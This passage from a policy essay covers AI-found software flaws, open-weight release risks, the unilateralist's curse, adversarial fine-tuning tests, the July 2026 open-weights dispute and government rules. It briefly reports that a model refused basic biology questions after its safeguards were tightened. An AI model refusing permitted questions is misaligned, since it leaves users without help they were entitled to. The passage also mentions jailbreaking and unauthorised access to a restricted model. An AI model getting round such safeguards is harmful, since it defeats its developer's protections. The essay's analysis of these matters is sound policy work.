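| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
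| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be fixed | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them. Some of the rest may not need fixing, because Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside check. But several maintainers told Anthropic that they were overwhelmed, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly.

The defenders' head start ended in August 2026, when GLM-5.3 brought roughly comparable hacking ability to public weights. Early in September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 421 fixes on Anthropic's dashboard but only 202 in its detailed ledger. The head start had therefore produced a few hundred known fixes in open-source projects, plus an unknown number in the partners' own products, which could easily be the larger share. Companies using another Anthropic tool patched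 more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, partly because they were working on their own code and didn't have to wait for a volunteer.

Garrity also questioned how serious the flaws were. Of the flaws that both Anthropic's model and the maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that way. Only one of five flaws reported in the widely used program curl was real. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws, but these figures come from Anthropic's records or from curl's maintainer. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it.

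Anthropic's ledger partly addresses the complaint about trust. For each flaw, Anthropic first publishes a hash of the details, which reveals nothing useful to an attacker. When it later releases the details, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the company hasn't changed them. The hash can't show that the flaw was serious or help anyone whose software is still unpatched.

The backlog is also dangerous because someone could steal it. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 of those had gone to maintainers, leaving about 4,100 unreported. Maintainers may already know about some of these or not intend to fix them, but a thief could skip the work of finding the rest. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says the company will gradually move its support from finding flaws to fixing them, which is where defenders now need the help.

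Restricted hosting can also fail if outsiders gain access, as a Discord group did with Mythos. With ordinary hosting, users can also jailbreak the model. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that after Anthropic tightened Fable 5's safeguards against jailbreaks, some users said it refused basic biology questions.

Withholding avoids these problems only as long as the secret is kept. The National Security Agency delayed Microsoft's patch by keeping quiet about EternalBlue, and the tool leaked anyway. Keeping a flaw secret from the people who could fix it makes any later leak worse. Withholding makes more sense for something nobody can fix, if others are unlikely to find it soon.

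### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten groups have the same dangerous finding, and releasing it would in fact be a mistake. All ten mean well, but each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging release to be safe. If their judgments are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65.$$

When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member effectively decides for everyone, even if nobody is reckless or selfish. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper.

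Requiring at least two of the ten groups to judge a release safe would cut the chance of a mistaken release from 65 to 26 per cent. Requiring all ten to agree would risk blocking a release that was a good idea. If each group had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly objecting, there would be a 65 per cent chance that at least one blocked it.

Real groups don't judge independently, because they read the same papers and use the same tests. If all ten relied on one faulty test, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance of a mistaken release would be only 10 per cent. But a second opinion from someone who used the same test would be nearly worthless, so it is better to ask somebody who would approach the question differently.

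Bostrom and colleagues suggest that if only one group wants to act, it should treat the others' restraint as evidence that it is mistaken. This is good advice when the others have considered the same finding. But the first person to discover something can't conclude anything from the silence of people who don't know about it, and has to consult them, as Microsoft's researchers did.

### Testing weights as an attacker would change them

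A developer that plans to publish a model's weights needs to know beforehand what others could modify the model to do. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained versions of it for biological and hacking misuse and compared them with hosted models and other open-weight models.

Zhang reports that on a test of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons, the larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's best hosted models. The best models tested came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Other open-weight models, from DeepSeek and Moonshot, did about as well as gpt-oss. According to Zhang, OpenAI concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities and went ahead with it. The existence of similar public models is a reasonable argument for that decision, though small increases in publicly available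 capability can add up.

This kind of test is much better than testing refusals, but it is only as good as the developer's imitation of an attacker. Outsiders may have better training data or use a technique invented a year after the release. Zhang cites the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told a Canadian parliamentary hearing that current tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

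Tse and colleagues base their 2026 framework for open-weight models on such tests. In the green zone, the developer can release the model to everyone because even maliciously altered versions would pose an acceptable risk. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or stages access, and in the red zone, it suspends the release. An ability that is too dangerous in an open model may be acceptable in a hosted one, which has further protections.

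The framework also distinguishes between ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and attackers with resources like the developer's, and advises planning for the strongest of them. Developers should repeat the tests whenever they change the training data, the model's tools or the way they release it.

All this is sensible, but the framework sets no numerical limit for release. It relies on a "holistic judgment" of the model's abilities, its likely users, the setting and society's ability to cope. A developer that badly wants to publish could probably justify placing its model in the green zone. An outside reviewer with the power to block release would make the tests much more convincing.

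### The dispute of July 2026

The launch of Kimi K3 in July alarmed some American officials, who were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July an open letter led by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, urged Washington not to restrict open weights. More than 270 companies and other organisations eventually signed the letter, which appears on Microsoft's website as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, leaving Anthropic the only leading AI developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

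The signatories argue that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and free customers from depending on one supplier. They concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them. But they say that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that many independent researchers will find and fix more problems than a few companies can. They also warn that hosted models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect.

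Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that he does not support a ban on open-weight models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026). In the full statement, published by Anthropic, he calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argues that banning American businesses from using open models would be pointless because the likely attackers aren't legitimate American businesses. He asks instead for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

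Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Anthropic sells access to hosted ones. But Google and OpenAI also sell hosted models and signed the letter anyway, so commercial interest doesn't fully explain who took which side.

The two documents agree on more than the publicity suggested. Neither supports a ban, and both support targeted rules against the improper copying of hosted models. They differ mainly on whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The letter discusses computer security and doesn't mention biological weapons. Amodei's main counterexample is biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while a defence would take years at best. Both could be right about their own examples. Even in computer security, Glasswing supports only half of the letter's claim, since defenders with a strong model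 found flaws very quickly but fixed many of them slowly.

They also disagree about when to act. The letter calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests before release. Waiting for harm avoids restricting models that turn out to be safe, but it is a poor rule when nobody can recall the weights, particularly if the first demonstrated harm could be an epidemic.

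The strongest practical objection to compulsory testing came from the investor David Sacks, who compared it to the American offices that issue driving licences. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) quotes him predicting that models would wait in long queues for approval and that China would not adopt the same rules. Dario Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest. Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 shows that at least one Chinese developer will delay a model for safety testing, but a voluntary two-week delay is weak evidence that the Chinese government would accept a binding international rule.

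### Using the lead to prepare

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, thinks both sides of the older argument about the spread of dangerous models miss the point. Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* responds to a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to prevent that spread by tracking chips, guarding weights and building in safeguards.

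The computing power needed for a given level of AI ability keeps falling. Something that needs one of the world's largest computing clusters today may run on a gaming computer in a couple of years. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until the authorities had to watch everyone who owned a large plot of land. Controls would become more intrusive and less effective every year.

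But Toner doesn't think that settles the matter in favour of openness, since the dangerous ability would still be spreading. Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", which governments and companies should use to prepare. They could help power and water companies improve their security, screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many viruses. Modest delays to release are worthwhile if people use the extra time. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* similarly argues that testing before release could give defenders longer to prepare, even though competitors will catch up within months.

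This position is the most realistic, but recent leads look too short for much of the work it requires. At hacking, open models have been four to seven months behind the leading models. A large company can patch its own software in that time, but a hospital may not be able to replace old equipment, and nobody can develop and distribute a new vaccine that quickly. Toner admits that very fast progress could overwhelm the plan, and that a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public more dangerous.

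The buffer can also start earlier, when people can confidently predict a capability, and Toner thought it had already started for some biological risks by early 2025. That makes forecasting at least as important as delaying release. It also gives compulsory testing a second use, because defenders could learn from the best hosted models' results what the public will probably have within a year. Toner thinks chip controls can limit who builds the most powerful models, as Amodei hopes, but can't stop a given capability from eventually reaching home computers.

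### What governments require

Most of the rules so far require developers to test models or publish information, but leave the release decision to them. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage risks. Under the European Union's AI Act and its code of practice, developers of the most capable general models must test them against attack, protect them from theft and report serious incidents, even if they publish the weights. Anyone who modifies a model enough to substantially change its abilities or risks can become subject to a developer's duties. This may work for companies, but anonymous uploaders are unlikely to comply.

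In China, the national cybersecurity standards committee has called on developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, warn users of risks and say which uses they prohibit. Zhang found that government bodies in Britain and the United States recognised that restricting access to model weights is one of the strongest safeguards, but had no clear procedure for deciding when to do it.

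The United States has intervened more directly in hosted models, case by case. The Fable 5 order used export controls, which normally govern sales abroad, but it also covered foreign nationals inside the country. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. The government then required a preview of GPT-5.6 before its wider release in July.
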